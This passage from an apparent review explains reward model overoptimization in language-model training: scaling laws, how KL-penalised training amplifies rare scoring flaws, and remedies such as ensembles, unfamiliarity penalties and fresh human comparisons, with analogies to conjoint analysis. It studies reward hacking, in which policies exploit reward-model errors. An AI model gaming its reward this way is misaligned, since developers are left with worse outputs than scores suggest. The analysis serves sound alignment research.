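Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. (They also devised the sign estimator.) In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

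σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, allowing the policy to move further doesn't help, because the data can't identify better answers. If σ is 1, p is 0.01 and K is large, the limit is 3.26 with 10,000 comparisons, 3.90 with 100,000 and 4.45 with a million. The KL divergence that the data can support also grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the number of comparisons doubles.

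To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better than √(ln M). The experiments show clearly that returns to more data diminish steeply, but show less clearly which of the two logarithmic formulas is right.

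The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A conjoint study can predict choices among products that nobody judged, because it estimates a value for each product feature (a part-worth) and adds these values up. Real reward models are somewhere between these two cases, and one that generalized better could exceed the theory's limit.

Gold models again supplied the labels in this experiment. Math problems allow a more direct test, because a program can check the answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and used a reward model to pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent when the reward model chose from all 512 solutions. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell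 from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. The reward model was an older one, but measuring these declines didn't require another reward model.

### How training reweights the starting model's answers

Training with a KL penalty of weight β can make a rare error common, because it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. Suppose 99.9 percent of a starting model's answers are ordinary, with a true reward and a score of 0. The other 0.1 percent contain a flaw that makes their true reward −1, but the reward model gives them a score of 5.

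| Penalty weight β | Factor for flawed answers | Share of flawed answers | Average squared error of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 148 | 13% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 96% | 34 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its average error grows almost a thousandfold because the answers change. The relevant measure is therefore its accuracy on the high-scoring answers that the trained policy will write, rather than its average accuracy on the starting model's answers. This is one reason benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy.

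The same reweighting doesn't cause this damage when errors are independent and normal. If true value and error both have a variance of 1, reweighting raises the average score by 2/β and the average true value by 1/β, so half the gain in score is a gain in true value, as in best-of-N sampling. The KL divergence is 1/β², so true value grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which matches the first term in Gao and colleagues' curves.

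Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze the problem for a small neural network and a simplified reward. A small average error on the starting model's outputs does not guarantee a good policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where rewards are high. A lower β puts more weight on good outputs but also on these errors, so only a certain range of β works well. They propose weighting training examples by the same exponential factor, so that examples with higher rewards count more. If an imperfect reward model supplies those weights, the range of β that works narrows.

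### Distance penalties

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty limited overoptimization no better than stopping training early. At the same KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL divergence is also sometimes the wrong measure. It can be large because a policy has changed its wording but not its quality, or small even though the policy has started exploiting a serious error. In the example above, raising the share of flawed answers from 0.1 to 13 percent takes a KL divergence of only about 0.5, which is less than that of best-of-N sampling with four answers.

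Choice modelers impose a limit similar to a KL penalty when they search only among attribute levels they tested. Their limit applies to each product, while a KL penalty applies to the policy's answers on average and allows an occasional strange one. Liu and colleagues mention in a review that some robust product-line methods also use the KL divergence, but to limit how wrong the choice model could be rather than how unusual the product is.

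### Ensembles

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts an error variance of 1 to 0.25. With the setup in this section's first table, that raises the true value of the highest-scoring option out of 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.90. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.63 and the true value rises only to 2.54. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share, such as a preference for length learned from the same comparisons.

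A more cautious rule uses the lowest of the models' scores, so an answer does well only if every model gives it a high score. Aouad et al. cite work by Thomas Coste et al. and Jacob Eisenstein et al. as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. The title of Eisenstein's paper states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Ensembles are the remedy with the closest counterpart in choice modeling. Bertsimas and Mišić's 100 re-estimated models are an ensemble, and their robust product line maximizes the lowest of the 100 predictions. Hierarchical Bayes provides an ensemble without extra estimation because it already produces many plausible draws of the population's preferences. Designing for the worst of 100 such draws raised worst-case revenue by 2.5 percent compared with designing for their average. The results for different model types suggest that an ensemble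 should include models that make different assumptions, not just copies of one model trained on different samples.

### Pessimism toward unfamiliar answers

Instead of comparing several models, a developer can estimate how unfamiliar each answer is and lower its score accordingly. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers for typical answers. On an unusual answer, the small network's predictions are less accurate, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

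cautious score = reward − λ · prediction error

The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems and tested on three benchmarks. The table shows its peak accuracy and its accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
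| Most familiar answer, ignoring reward | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other benchmarks. But on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty may therefore help partly because typical answers to these tasks are more likely to be right. For a request for an original story, the most familiar answer may instead be the dullest.

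Yu and colleagues argue that limiting the policy's overall distance from the starting model is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. Their own penalty distinguishes between answers, but it doesn't separate unusual mistakes from unusual insights either.

Conjoint analysts can calculate this kind of uncertainty directly. The information matrix they use to design a survey also gives a standard error for the predicted utility of any product, including one that nobody has judged. The standard error is large for a combination that the survey hardly covered, and a cautious company could subtract a multiple of it from the predicted utility before choosing a product. It is calculated on the assumption that the model's form is correct, so it would not reveal a missing interaction. A deep reward model has no equally simple formula, so Yu and colleagues have to use a substitute.

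### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Unlike these remedies, collecting new comparisons adds information about what people think of the new answers. Developers can pause training, have people compare answers from the current policy, retrain the reward model on the results, and then continue.

In the reweighting example, 1,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers would include about two flawed answers, too few for the reward model to learn from. After training with β at 1, another 1,000 comparisons would include about 260. Optimization makes the error more harmful but also much easier to find, as long as the annotators notice the flaw.

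Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by

β · d · ln k

With α at 1, β at 0.3 and d at 10, the gold score would be 3.1 with one reward model and 7.3 with four rounds, each using a new reward model. These scores are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting model, and that the distances covered in each round add up. Even if both assumptions hold, the new rounds don't remove the ordinary selection error in α.

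Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) say in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that retraining a large reward model at every step would take too much computation. Their method keeps most of the reward model fixed and updates only a small part, which also receives the policy's internal activations as input. It raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3 percent on a summarization task, without new human labels. However, the new training pairs are the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If it scores a flawed answer highest, the update will reinforce that error, so the method can't replace fresh human comparisons.

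Adaptive surveys also collect new answers during a study, but they choose questions to learn the respondent's tastes, not to test products that an optimizer has found. A company has good reason to survey people again about its five winning bags because, as Bertsimas and Mišić point out, product-line decisions are infrequent and hard to reverse. A developer can repeat the cycle many times before release, which has no real equivalent in product-line design.

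Human evaluations are also subject to selection error when they are used to choose the best version. Suppose a developer measures the win rates of ten equally good versions of a policy, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The version with the highest measured win rate will, on average, appear about 3 points better than it is. Measuring that version again with new prompts and new annotators gives an estimate without this bias, and a company can do the same for its chosen product with a second sample of customers.
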